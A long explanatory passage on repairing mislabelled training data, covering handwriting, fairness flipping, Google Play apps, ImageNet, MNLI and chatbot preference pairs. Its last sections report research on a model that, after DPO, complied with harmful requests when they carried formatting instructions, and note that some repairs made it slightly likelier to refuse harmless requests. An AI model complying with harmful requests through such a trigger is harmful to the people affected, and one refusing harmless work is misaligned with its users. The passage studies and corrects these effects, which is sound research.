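Larson and Leach also tested their models on 1,002 documents from other sources, mostly recent ones that had never been on paper. Every model did better on them after training on corrected labels. The seven image networks gained 10.0 to 15.7 points and BERT gained 5.1, while the linear classifier on words gained only 1.1. LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7 to 97.2 percent.

This is good evidence that the repair taught the models something real, since the old filing errors and codes could not help them there. For several models, the gain was much larger than on the corrected test set. But the researchers who made the repair also chose and labelled these documents, using the same criteria, so some of the gain may be agreement with their conventions. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from one category, the 176 handwritten pages. The versions trained on the original labels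 got 16 to 31 percent of those pages right, and the retrained versions got 93 percent. Few people would dispute which pages are handwritten, so that part of the gain does not depend on a fine point of definition.

### Cleaning the test data or the training data

Models often score better after a dataset is repaired, but if both the training and test sets were cleaned, the improvement may come from cleaning the test set alone. Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*. Their networks transcribe lines of handwriting, so each label is a line of text. The measure is the character error rate, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the network's transcription into the recorded one, divided by the length of the recorded one. Lower is better.

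Al-azzawi and colleagues trained a network on each dataset until its error rate on validation data stopped improving, then ranked the lines by how much the network's transcription differed from the recorded one. People checked the lines with an error rate above 25 percent. Among the 50 highest-ranked lines in each part of the three noisiest datasets, 68 to 90 percent were bad. Some had the wrong text, and others were badly cut, upside down, in another script, or not text at all. The team removed the bad lines and did not try to correct them.

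The table gives character error rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. A sixth dataset, in Persian, had no detected errors.

| Dataset | Bad lines in training data | Bad lines in test data | Nothing cleaned | Test data cleaned | Both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KHATT (Arabic) | 0.9% | none found | 8.46 | same as before | 8.41 |
| Muharaf (historical Arabic) | 6.4% | 9.4% | 10.11 | 8.47 | 8.26 |
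| PHTI (Pashto) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 8.22 | 7.42 | 7.33 |
| NUST-UHWR (Urdu) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 6.70 | 6.42 | 6.45 |
| Ajami (Hausa and Fulfulde) | 8.5% | 9.2% | 10.59 | 9.42 | 8.78 |

Cleaning the test data accounts for about 90 percent of the improvement on Muharaf and PHTI, and for 65 percent on Ajami. On the Urdu data, removing five test lines lowered the error rate by 0.28 points, and removing three training lines had no effect. Cleaner training data clearly helped only on Ajami, lowering the error rate by 0.64 points. The significance tests compare the first score with the last, so they cannot show whether the gain from cleaner training data is real, except on KHATT, where the test data did not change.

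Cleaning the test data had a larger effect than cleaning the training data. A direct explanation is that a bad test line adds its full error to the average, while a bad training line can have little effect on the network if most of the others are good. Al-azzawi and colleagues give a less direct explanation, the small size of the test sets. That cannot be the whole reason, since the share of bad lines was about the same in training and test data for PHTI and Ajami.

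The researchers also did not test a network trained on cleaned lines against the uncleaned test data. It might well have done worse there. Of the 86 bad lines in the Ajami test set, 44 were in another script, and many of these were isolated numerals that a network trained on the raw data could often read. A network that had seen fewer numerals in training would probably misread more of them. That would be a loss for anyone whose documents contain numerals, even if the researchers counted such lines as errors.

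### Flipping labels for fairness

Labels that record past decisions can be biased against a group, so some researchers flip them. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*, call their version massaging. Suppose a bank approved loans for 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. The method trains a classifier to rank the applicants, then changes "no" to "yes" for the highest-ranked rejected women and "yes" to "no" for the lowest-ranked approved men. In each group, it starts with the labels in which the classifier has the least confidence.

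The number of flips in each direction is

M = d · n₁ · n₂ / (n₁ + n₂),

where d is the gap between the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. In the example, M = 0.2 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 50. After 50 flips each way, both groups have 250 approvals, and the total number of approvals is still 500.

Now suppose the test records have the same gap, and a model trained on the repaired labels makes exactly the decisions the repair would make there. It disagrees with 100 of 1,000 recorded decisions, so its accuracy on the original labels is 90 percent. If the gap came from bias and the flips are right, its true accuracy is 100 percent. If the gap reflected real differences in ability to repay, its true accuracy is 90 percent and the repair did harm. The score on the original labels is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is true.

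In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticise researchers who assume that labels are biased when designing fair classifiers, then measure accuracy against those same labels. They varied the amount and type of bias in controlled experiments and found that, when the evaluation accounted for it, the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and the two sometimes improved together. But they knew how much bias there was because they controlled it, whereas a bank does not know, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

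Some test labels can be checked against outside data. In the American health-care program that used costs as a stand-in for illness, a test set labelled with costs would have hidden the problem, but direct measures of patients' health revealed it.

### How to test a repair

A fair test needs both sets of labels, but people don't have to recheck the whole test set.

1. Split the data before looking for errors, put near-copies on the same side of the split, and then leave the test set fixed.
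2. Train the detector and choose its cut-off without using the test data. A leak can create a gain by itself, as in the Google Play data, where the gain vanished after the researchers fixed one.
3. Train one model on the original labels and one on the repaired labels with the same settings, and repeat both with different random seeds. Add a control that changes the same number of random labels.
4. Find the test items on which the original and the repaired model disagree, and have people label them from written criteria. The labellers should see neither the recorded label nor the models' answers.
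5. Score both models on the original labels and on the corrected ones, using the same items each time. Drop any item that has no single true label from both comparisons, and report how many there were.

The fourth step saves most of the checking. When two models give the same answer, correcting the label changes both scores equally, so only the disagreements affect the difference between them. In the toy case, the models disagree on at least 870 of the 10,000 items, and possibly not many more. Checking these items gives a fair comparison of the two models, but measuring their actual accuracy also requires checking a random sample of the items on which they agree.

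The items on which the two models disagree also show how much of a gain could be luck. If the repaired model is right on 60 of them and the original on 40, the net gain is 20 items. Chance alone would shift the net gain by about 10 items either way, so a gain of 20 is only just convincing.

If the repaired model scores higher on the corrected labels and lower on the original ones, the choice depends on what the classifier is for. Someone who wants to know what kind of page they have should use the repaired model, but an archive that wants new pages filed the way its staff have always filed them might reasonably keep the original model.

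## When does repairing the labels change nothing?

Repairing labels can make no difference, even in a fair test. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues flipped or removed the suspect labels in their data on Google Play apps, and neither repair improved the classifier. Their study illustrates several reasons why a repair can fail to help, and includes a data leak that looked like an improvement and a diagnostic that is easy to misread.

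### Three detectors and 870,514 apps

As before, "removed" means only that an app had disappeared from the store, as 56.1 percent had. The other apps are labelled "stable". The classifier predicts the label from 47 facts about each app, such as its downloads, permissions and time since the last update. It combines 11 models built from decision trees and reached an AUC of 0.794, close to the 0.792 of the published model it copies.

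Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran three detectors over all the apps.

- Isolation Forest looks for unusual apps. It splits the data at random points on random features until each app stands alone, and flags the apps that end up alone soonest. It judges each app against others with the same label, and its setting made it flag 5 percent of them, or 43,527 apps.
- The neighbour vote flags an app if most of its five nearest neighbours have the other label. It flagged 232,125 apps.
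- The third detector flags an app if logistic regression, under five-fold cross-validation, predicts the other label. It flagged 264,694 apps.

They took the strongest candidates to be the 7,598 apps that all three detectors flagged. But requiring Isolation Forest to agree made the flagged set 17 times smaller without making it much more precise. The other two detectors both flagged 129,284 apps, and Isolation Forest flagged 5.9 percent of those, barely more than the 5 percent it flags overall.

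### Flipping and removing the flagged apps

The flipping tests changed the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged. The looser settings let Isolation Forest flag 20 percent of the apps, and the last of these settings also used 50 neighbours instead of five.

| Flipped apps | Labels flipped | Test AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7941 | – |
| Flagged by all three, standard settings | 3,021 | 0.7935 | −0.0006 |
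| Flagged by all three, looser | 11,120 | 0.7942 | +0.0001 |
| Flagged by all three, looser, 50 neighbours | 13,395 | 0.7886 | −0.0055 |

The first test flipped fewer than 7,598 labels because only 348,248 of the apps were available for training. Even the largest set of flips changed under 4 percent of the labels.

For removal, they trained a single model on 609,359 apps, so the baseline is slightly different.

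| Removed apps | Number removed | Test AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7927 | – |
| Flagged by all three | 5,288 | 0.7924 | −0.0003 |
| Flagged by Isolation Forest | 30,430 | 0.7909 | −0.0018 |
| Flagged by the neighbour vote | 162,690 | 0.7879 | −0.0048 |
| Flagged by logistic regression | 185,451 | 0.7695 | −0.0232 |
| Flagged by any of the three | 275,254 | 0.7709 | −0.0218 |

Which apps were removed mattered far more than how many, although the losses mostly grew with the number removed. Logistic regression removed only 14 percent more apps than the neighbour vote, but its loss was almost five times as large. The 11-model classifier scored 0.7742 when each model trained on a sample of 2,000 apps, which is better than the 0.7695 from the 423,908 apps left after the logistic regression filter.

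The likely explanation is that the filter left only apps whose label logistic regression had predicted correctly, so a tree model trained on them can learn little beyond what logistic regression had already learned. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues had deliberately used a different kind of model as the detector, so that it would not simply remove the apps that were difficult for their classifier. This choice avoided that problem but passed on the limits of the simpler model to their classifier.

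### A gain that came from a leak

In an earlier version of the experiment, flipping raised the AUC slightly. The gain disappeared once Dobles Montalvan and colleagues drew the validation set once and kept it fixed. They don't give the size of the early gain or explain exactly how the leak produced it, but they warn that if the validation data are redrawn or cleaned along with the training data, a better score may only mean that the validation set has become easier.

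Suppose a spam filter's predictions match 9,000 of 10,000 validation labels, and a detector then flips 300 of the 1,000 labels that don't match. Agreement rises from 90 to 93 percent, although the filter hasn't changed. It would rise even if all 300 original labels were right. The same thing happens, but is harder to notice, when someone repairs the whole dataset before splitting it.

The final version still has one leak. The detectors ran on all 870,514 apps, including the 261,155 test apps. Whether a training app was flagged depended partly on the labels of nearby test apps, and flipping it moved its label towards theirs. If the leak has any effect, it should favour flipping, which makes the lack of a gain more convincing. The same leak would be a serious problem in a study that did find a gain.

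### Why the flagged apps look reversed

Changing the flagged labels didn't help, but Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also tested whether those labels were wrong. They trained models only on flagged apps and evaluated them on the ordinary test set. The model trained on the 3,021 apps flagged by all three detectors had an AUC of 0.25, and the one trained on the apps flagged by logistic regression had an AUC of 0.24. Both are far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so these models ranked the test apps backwards. The researchers call this their strongest evidence of systematic labelling problems, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove any particular label wrong.

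If a model trained only on the flagged examples has an AUC below 0.5 on the full data, that is much weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks, because correct labels can give the same result. Suppose an error-free record of 1,000 days shows rain on 350 of the 500 days with humid mornings and on 150 of the 500 days with dry mornings. The rule "humid mornings bring rain" is right on 700 days. If the other 300 are flagged, every flagged day has either a humid morning and no rain or a dry morning and rain. A model trained on those days alone learns that humid mornings bring no rain, and its AUC on the full record is 0.30, compared with 0.70 for the original rule.

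The same holds for any detector that flags disagreement with a two-class classifier. Every label in the flagged set is the opposite of the classifier's prediction, so a model trained there learns the classifier's rule in reverse. Reversing a ranking turns an AUC of A into 1 − A, so an AUC of 0.24 suggests that the logistic regression would score about 0.76, which is plausible for a classifier that got 70 percent of the apps right. The diagnostic therefore mostly measures how good the detector's classifier is. The rule is so simple inside the flagged set that 3,021 apps are enough to learn it.

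Models trained on the apps that Isolation Forest selected scored 0.60 and 0.68, above chance. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues took this contrast as a sign that the diagnostic detects wrong labels and not just strange apps. But Isolation Forest doesn't select apps for contradicting a prediction, so there is no reason to expect its apps to look reversed.

The comparison of flagged and unflagged apps has the same weakness, because the detectors flagged apps for resembling removed ones. Flagged "stable" apps had gone an average of 580 days without an update, against 257 for other stable apps, and like removed apps, they had fewer downloads and more signs of spam.

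A better test needs information that the detectors didn't use. The study has some from VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, and Quark Engine, which rates how risky an app's code looks. Both tools confirmed 19,027 of the removals at the strictest setting. If apps flagged by all three detectors were as common in this group as among all removed apps, it would contain about 129 of them, but it had only 55. So the removed apps that the detectors flagged are less likely to be malware. This supports some of the flags but doesn't settle whether the labels are wrong, because Google also removes apps for spam and other violations that an antivirus scan wouldn't detect. Among stable apps, flagged ones were about as common in the confirmed group as expected, after adjusting for app age.

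### Proxy labels that look right to a detector

When a developer loses interest in a small game and withdraws it, the label "removed" is correct even though the game broke no rules. None of the three detectors is likely to flag it, because they all learn from the labels what a removed app looks like, and removed apps tend to be neglected. They had gone 614 days without an update on average, against 371 days for stable apps, and had fewer downloads. An abandoned game fits that pattern. If such withdrawals are common, they are part of what the detectors treat as normal.

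By contrast, the removed apps that the detectors flagged are recently updated, with long descriptions and many downloads. Developers may have withdrawn some of them for business reasons. Google may have removed others for violations, in which case the "removed" label is correct and flipping it destroys a valuable example. The store data doesn't show which explanation applies to a given app.

The test labels also record whether an app disappeared, so models score higher for reproducing the original labels, as Larson and Leach found with scanned documents. A classifier that had learned to predict rule-breaking could therefore score lower than the one it replaced. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the flagged apps by hand to build a corrected test set. That would help only if the checkers could find out why each app disappeared, which the store listing doesn't show.

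### Hard examples with correct labels

Proxy labels aside, a classifier disagrees with a label because the label is wrong or the example is hard. How often each reason applies depends on how strict the detector is. Researchers can measure this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because people have relabelled all of them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 103 image classifiers on these images and counted the wrong labels among those where the classifiers disagreed with the original label. By the main relabelling, 11.1 percent of all the original labels were wrong.

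A single ResNet-50, a standard image network, disagreed with the labels on about a quarter of the images. Only 28 percent of those images had a wrong label. In the rest, the network was wrong or the image contained several objects. If these were training data, dropping that quarter would cut the noise rate from 11 percent to between 5 and 6 percent, but it would also remove about 9,000 correctly labelled images that the network still had to learn. Relabelling with such low precision would make things worse.

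When all 66 classifiers in the main group missed an image, the label was wrong 61 percent of the time. In another 26 percent of cases, the label was correct but the image showed several objects. Requiring all the classifiers to miss an image is therefore a much better way to detect wrong labels, but only 1,892 images met that condition, and they contained about a fifth of all the wrong labels. Each time Guo tightened the screen enough to halve the number of images, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. Using the Google Play detectors involved the same choice between a set too small to change much and a large one full of useful examples.

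Hard examples matter most when a model could do well on the rest of the data by using a shortcut. MNLI contains about 400,000 sentence pairs, in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs that share many words are usually labelled "entailment" (the first implies the second), so a model can score well by counting shared words. HANS tests for this shortcut with 30,000 constructed pairs, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which share every word although the first doesn't imply the second.

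Sweeney (2021), a master's thesis at the University of Washington titled *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, ran three detectors on MNLI. They were dataset cartography, the confident learning software Cleanlab, and an ensemble of ten simple classifiers that flagged an example if most of them rejected its label. Each flagged around 5 or 6 percent of the data. Sweeney removed all the flagged examples without checking them, then retrained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. As a control, Sweeney also retrained it after removing the same number of random examples.

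| | Cartography | Cleanlab | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples flagged | 19,636 | 24,687 | 20,684 |
| Really wrong, of 102 checked by hand | 88% | 55% | 9.8% |
| HANS pairs without entailment, flagged data removed | 10.8% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| HANS pairs without entailment, random data removed | 11.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| Ordinary MNLI test pairs, flagged data removed | 75.3% | 35.4% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary MNLI test pairs, random data removed | 78.3% | 76.0% | 74.5% |

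The last four rows give accuracy. A model trained on all of MNLI got 60.8 percent of the non-entailment HANS pairs right, so removal seems to have greatly reduced accuracy. Sweeney suggests that the detectors removed the counterexamples to the shortcut, since those are the pairs a model gets wrong.

The idea is reasonable, but these results don't support it. Removing random pairs hurt almost as much as removing flagged ones, and losing a random twentieth of 400,000 examples should hardly matter. The drop from 61 to about 10 percent more likely comes from variation in HANS scores between training runs, or from some difference between the baseline run and the others. The Cleanlab model's training run seems to have failed, since the model labelled every HANS pair "entailment" and scored 35.4 percent on ordinary pairs, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. Each condition was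 run only once, and Sweeney notes that more runs would be needed.

The hand-checked row is more useful. The cartography and Cleanlab samples came from the top 500 of each list, so the precision of the other 19,000 or 24,000 flagged pairs is unknown and probably lower. The ensemble's sample came from the roughly 14,000 pairs on which all ten classifiers rejected the label, and nine in ten of the labels checked were right. The ten classifiers all used the same features from the same trained model, so their votes were not independent. Guo's 66 networks were trained separately, which may be why their agreement was much more reliable.

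### Too little to gain

Even a perfect repair can't improve accuracy if the wrong labels weren't lowering it. Li and colleagues ran their label-swap audit on clean labels as a check, and removing what it flagged changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. In the handwriting data of Al-azzawi and colleagues, cleaning the training set made almost no difference where fewer than 1 percent of its lines were bad.

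With a lot of data, larger amounts of noise may not matter much either. By the rule of thumb used earlier, N labels with random noise η are worth about N(1 − 2η)² clean ones, so repairing labels is like collecting more data. If 20 percent of the Google Play labels were wrong at random and all 3,021 flips were correct, the flips were worth about 6 percent more data. But doubling the training samples from 50,000 to 100,000 apps raised the AUC only from 0.7938 to 0.7941. The classifier had stopped benefiting from more data of this kind, so the effect of another 6 percent would have been too small to see.

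By the same reasoning, repairs should help small datasets more than large ones, and *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) found this in two datasets with natural label errors. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, with labels that a program extracted from doctors' written reports. METER-ML has 86,599 aerial and satellite images of sites that may emit methane, such as landfills, with labels from public records that can be out of date. In both, experts had agreed on the test labels, so the test didn't share the errors of the training data.

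In one study, researchers trained models on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of each collection, with and without removing suspect labels. They found these labels by applying confident learning to the predictions of a simple classifier that used features from a large pretrained network. The gains from removal were largest between about 4,000 and 20,000 examples and faded as the data grew. With 5 percent of CheXpert, removal raised the AUC by 0.033 for enlarged hearts and 0.030 for partly collapsed lungs, but by only 0.003 for consolidation, and lowered it by 0.005 for fluid in the lungs. With 5 percent of METER-ML, it added 0.061 for landfills. On the larger fractions the differences were small in both directions, and for consolidation removal seemed to do harm from 25 percent upwards.

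How much was removed also mattered. Most of these images have several labels, one for each finding. Dropping only the suspect label worked well, but dropping the whole image when its labels looked bad overall did poorly. The best strategy, especially with little data, was to try many combinations of method and amount for each class and keep the one that scored highest on validation data. Experts also provided the validation labels, so part of the gain depends on clean labels that most owners of a small noisy dataset don't have.

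Srikanth and colleagues give two reasons for the fading gains. Models trained on more data are less sensitive to noise, and an imperfect detector also removes correct or informative examples. A third possible reason is that the final classifier was a simple one trained on fixed features, so it needed few examples to reach its limit.

*AQuA* compared four cleaning methods in 2,400 experiments on images, text, tables and time series, and removed whatever each method flagged. With three of the four, the retrained models were not significantly better than models trained on the uncleaned data. *AQuA* also attributes this to robust models. The averages below come from its scores for 16 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100. The noise column covers random errors, averaged over the noise rates tested.

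| Cleaning method | No noise added | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 69.7 |
| Neighbour vote | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| CINCER (margin between classes, with counterexamples) | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| Area under the margin | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Confident learning | 58.8 | 53.9 |

Robustness can explain only part of this, because the added noise lowered the models' scores by almost six points and the best method recovered less than a point and a half. The neighbour vote was the best of the four methods at finding the planted errors, but the models trained on its cleaned data were no better than the models trained on everything. Removing data hurt about as much as it helped. Confident learning did worst by a wide margin.

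Repairing labels does help when many of them are wrong. In *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), the gains from cleaning CIFAR-10 were clearest when 20 and 40 percent of the labels were wrong, while scores on handwritten digits, which are easy to tell apart, hardly changed. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, 36 percent of the labels on a set of aerial photos were wrong, and label correction raised the retrained model's F1 from 62.5 to 77.2.

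Repairs can also help when the new labels come from a much better labeller than the model being trained. Word sense disambiguation means deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The standard systems for it had been stuck at 79 to 83 percent for a decade. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes relabelling their training text with a leading language model and retraining three of these systems with no other changes. They gained several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. The Google Play detectors had no such outside source and could only compare the store's labels with one another.

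### Differences smaller than the spread between runs

Retraining gives a slightly different model each time because the random starting point and the data order change. A gain or loss smaller than that variation can't be told apart from luck.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues fixed every random seed at one value and ran no significance tests. Their scripts will reproduce the same numbers exactly, but won't show how much those numbers would vary with another seed. Their results for different sample sizes give a rough idea. Flipping the same 3,021 labels lowered the AUC by 0.0053 when each model trained on 50,000 apps, and by 0.0006 when each trained on 100,000. The effect of those flips is very unlikely to have been nine times larger in the first case, so most of the difference is probably chance. The largest change they saw from flipping, −0.0055, is about the same size as that difference,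 so it isn't good evidence that flipping did harm. A real gain of 0.001 could also easily have gone unnoticed.

How many runs it takes to see a small gain follows from the spread. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation s, and each version of the data gets k runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

s√(2/k).

If a version's score has standard deviation s across independent runs, the difference between the mean scores of two versions, each trained k times, has a standard error of s√(2/k). For a gain g to be at least twice that standard error, k must be at least 8s²/g². If s is 0.002 and the gain is 0.001, that means 32 runs of each version. Training both versions on the same splits with the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed, since some of the variation then cancels out.

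In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) repeated every comparison on 20 random splits, tested whether the difference was significant, and corrected for the large number of tests. They used Cleanlab to clean wrong labels in one clothing dataset with natural errors and in four other datasets where they had flipped 5 percent of the labels in one or all classes. They then trained seven kinds of classical model, such as decision trees and logistic regression, on the original and the cleaned training data.

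Cleaning the training labels significantly improved results in 17 of 91 comparisons, significantly worsened them in 20, and made no significant difference in 54. The test labels in these comparisons had also been cleaned with Cleanlab, which would tend to favour models trained on its cleaned labels. Cleaning the test labels raised the score in 68 of 91 comparisons, but some gain was to be expected because Cleanlab had changed those labels to agree better with a model's predictions.

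Results were worst on the clothing dataset, the only one with natural errors. Across both kinds of cleaning, 9 of its 14 comparisons were significantly negative. When people corrected its labels instead, the best model was significantly better than the best model after automatic cleaning.

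## Does swapping preference labels repair a language model?

Developers usually shape a chatbot's behaviour in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the language model learns to imitate example answers. It then trains on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another language model has labelled as preferred.

Preference labels are unreliable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with their own crowd workers on only about 63 percent of pairs. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of wrong labels in preference data at 20 to 40 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers is therefore an obvious repair to try.

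### Why a swap is a flipped label

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on preference pairs. Let s(y) be the logarithm of how many times more likely answer y has become since DPO began. The loss on a pair is

−ln σ(β[s(preferred) − s(rejected)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β is a constant. This is the log-loss of a two-class classifier, and the σ term is the model's confidence in the given label. Swapping the answers flips the label. A pair has only two possible labels, so swapping, like flipping a spam label, needs a precision above one half.

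At the start of DPO both values of s are zero, so the confidence is 0.5 on every pair. Each pair pushes the model towards one answer and away from the other. Removing the pair removes that push, while swapping it replaces the push with an equal one in the opposite direction, so a swap initially changes training twice as much as a removal. The earlier influence formula gives the same factor, 1/(1 − p) with p = 0.5.

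Unlike spam emails, many preference pairs have no true label, because the two answers are equally good or because people want different things from a chatbot.

### Earlier repairs of reward models

An older method trains a reward model on the pairs to score any answer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference pairs, changing only the order of the data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

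They checked this ranking on separate validation pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4 percent of those near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 with the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, swapping the labels on the lowest 500 would have corrected about five in six of them.

Wang and colleagues also split the training data into ten groups by average score and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on those groups with the labels swapped did much better. This result alone is weak evidence that the labels were wrong, just as the reversed ranking from the flagged Google Play apps was, and for the same reason. GPT-4's labels are better evidence because they come from outside the dataset.

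The repaired reward models scored lower on the original validation labels than models trained without any swapping or softening of labels. This is more direct evidence than the scanned documents gave that a repair can lower scores on the original test set. The unrepaired models' scores fluctuated on the pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, while the repaired models' scores were steady on both sets. Language models trained with the repaired reward models gave better answers to harmful prompts, in GPT-4's judgement, but improved less on ordinary requests.

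*RLTHF* (2025) trained one reward model on all the human labels and swapped the label on every pair where the model disagreed with it. This changed 25 percent of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in a set of summaries. On both datasets, DPO gave a better language model after the swaps than before. Flipping every disagreement should help only where the reward model makes fewer mistakes than the labellers.

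Gao and colleagues tested removal instead of swapping. They treated a large reward model's scores as correct, created wrong labels in three ways, and measured how often a small language model trained with DPO beat its earlier version. When less than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

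Their filter dropped pairs whose two answers had similar scores. With a threshold of 0.8, it removed more than half the data and still improved the model when the wrong labels came from errors in judging quality. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because random flips are as likely in pairs with very different scores as in pairs with similar ones.

For close pairs, removal works better than swapping. In one of their noise models, the chance of a wrong label is σ(−gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and γ sets the noise level. At their setting for 20 percent noise on summaries (γ = 0.9), the label is wrong half of the time if the scores are equal, 18 percent of the time at the filter's 0.8 threshold, and 8 percent at 0.9. Swapping helps only when a label is more likely to be wrong than right, which never happens in this model, even for the closest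 pairs. The filter also relied on the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and no developer has such a model.

Another option is to leave the labels alone and change the loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses each pair's content to estimate the chance that its label has flipped, and builds that estimate into the DPO loss.

### When the voters meant it

Some labels accurately record what people preferred but still teach a model the wrong thing. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found many such labels in data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one.

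Each answer was converted into a list of numbers, and a small network was trained to represent the difference between the two lists in a pair, using about four active features out of 32. A language model then described each feature in words. Refusal had the largest effect: with length held constant, an answer that refused the request had a 31-point lower chance of winning. In many of the pairs with the largest values for this feature, one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had complied.

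Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of those pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a separate benchmark rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (random guessing would score 25 percent). Accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and instruction following, didn't change measurably.

Here the detector picked out a kind of label that the developers did not want, and swapping those labels reversed the voters' choices. A reward model trained on the swapped labels would probably predict new votes on such requests less well, so held-out votes would be the wrong test. The repaired reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and Movva and colleagues did not train a chatbot with it.

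### A harmful habit that arose in DPO

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) went further and retrained the language model itself in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They used OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the versions from before and after DPO along with the training data.

After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request came with an instruction about length, tone or format. The effect was stronger in the larger 32B version. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to do this, so it is a more realistic test than most.

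The model probably learned this by accident from its training data. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. A refusal presumably got a low grade for helpfulness whatever the request.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs with a probe, a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for the habit.

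1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests with a language model, added formatting instructions, and kept the 150 on which only the model after DPO, and only with the instruction, gave a harmful answer.
2. They ran the harmful answer and the earlier model's refusal through the model from before DPO, and averaged its activations (the numbers it computes in one layer) over each answer. They subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe.
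3. They did the same subtraction for every training pair, the preferred answer minus the rejected one.
4. They sorted the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe, which is −1 if the two point in opposite directions.

Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests that had formatting instructions but hardly affected its responses to other harmful requests, so the probe's direction does influence this habit.

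In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, with cosines of 0.57 to 0.59, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest, with cosines of −0.57 to −0.63, the preferred answer refused and the rejected one complied. Swapping the labels in a pair reverses its difference vector, so a cosine of 0.58 becomes −0.58, and a pair that trained the model to comply now trains it to refuse.

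They then retrained the model with DPO on the changed data and tested it for harmful answers on 120 new prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model answered each prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | none noticeable |
| Swap the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | small loss |
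| Drop all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | none noticeable |

Swapping the flagged labels worked better than removing the pairs, as expected if most of those labels were wrong. Xiao and Aranguri take this as a sign that the data contains systematically mislabelled pairs, though they did not check the 30,000 pairs by hand. Performance in mathematics fell further as more pairs were swapped, which suggests that some had been labelled correctly and that swapping them taught the model to prefer the worse answer.

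Some of the labels are also a matter of opinion. One of the top five pairs involved a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and in one of the bottom five the preferred answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme. Training towards refusal in such cases risks making the model refuse harmless requests, which it did slightly more often after either dropping or swapping pairs.

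Dropping the four source models worked best, but it is also the least selective repair. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would discard about 37 percent of the pairs, compared with 8 percent for the top 30,000 pairs. The choice of models was also partly fitted to the test. Each ranking method picked a different four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe that scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 differences.

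### The probe against a judge and a gradient method

The same experiment compared the probe with two other ways to rank the pairs.

| Ranking method | How it ranks a pair | Cost for 378,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | cosine with the direction of the habit | about $30 |
| Gradient method | how well the pair's DPO gradient matches the gradients on 150 examples of the habit | about $320 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-5-mini) | toxicity of the preferred answer minus toxicity of the rejected one | about $500 |

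The gradient method is related to the influence detectors used for images. When the fewest pairs were removed, the gradient method and the judge both reduced the habit more than the probe did. The probe overtook them as the number grew, and at 30,000 pairs it had the largest effect for both dropping and swapping. A judge may therefore be the better choice if only a few thousand pairs can be changed.

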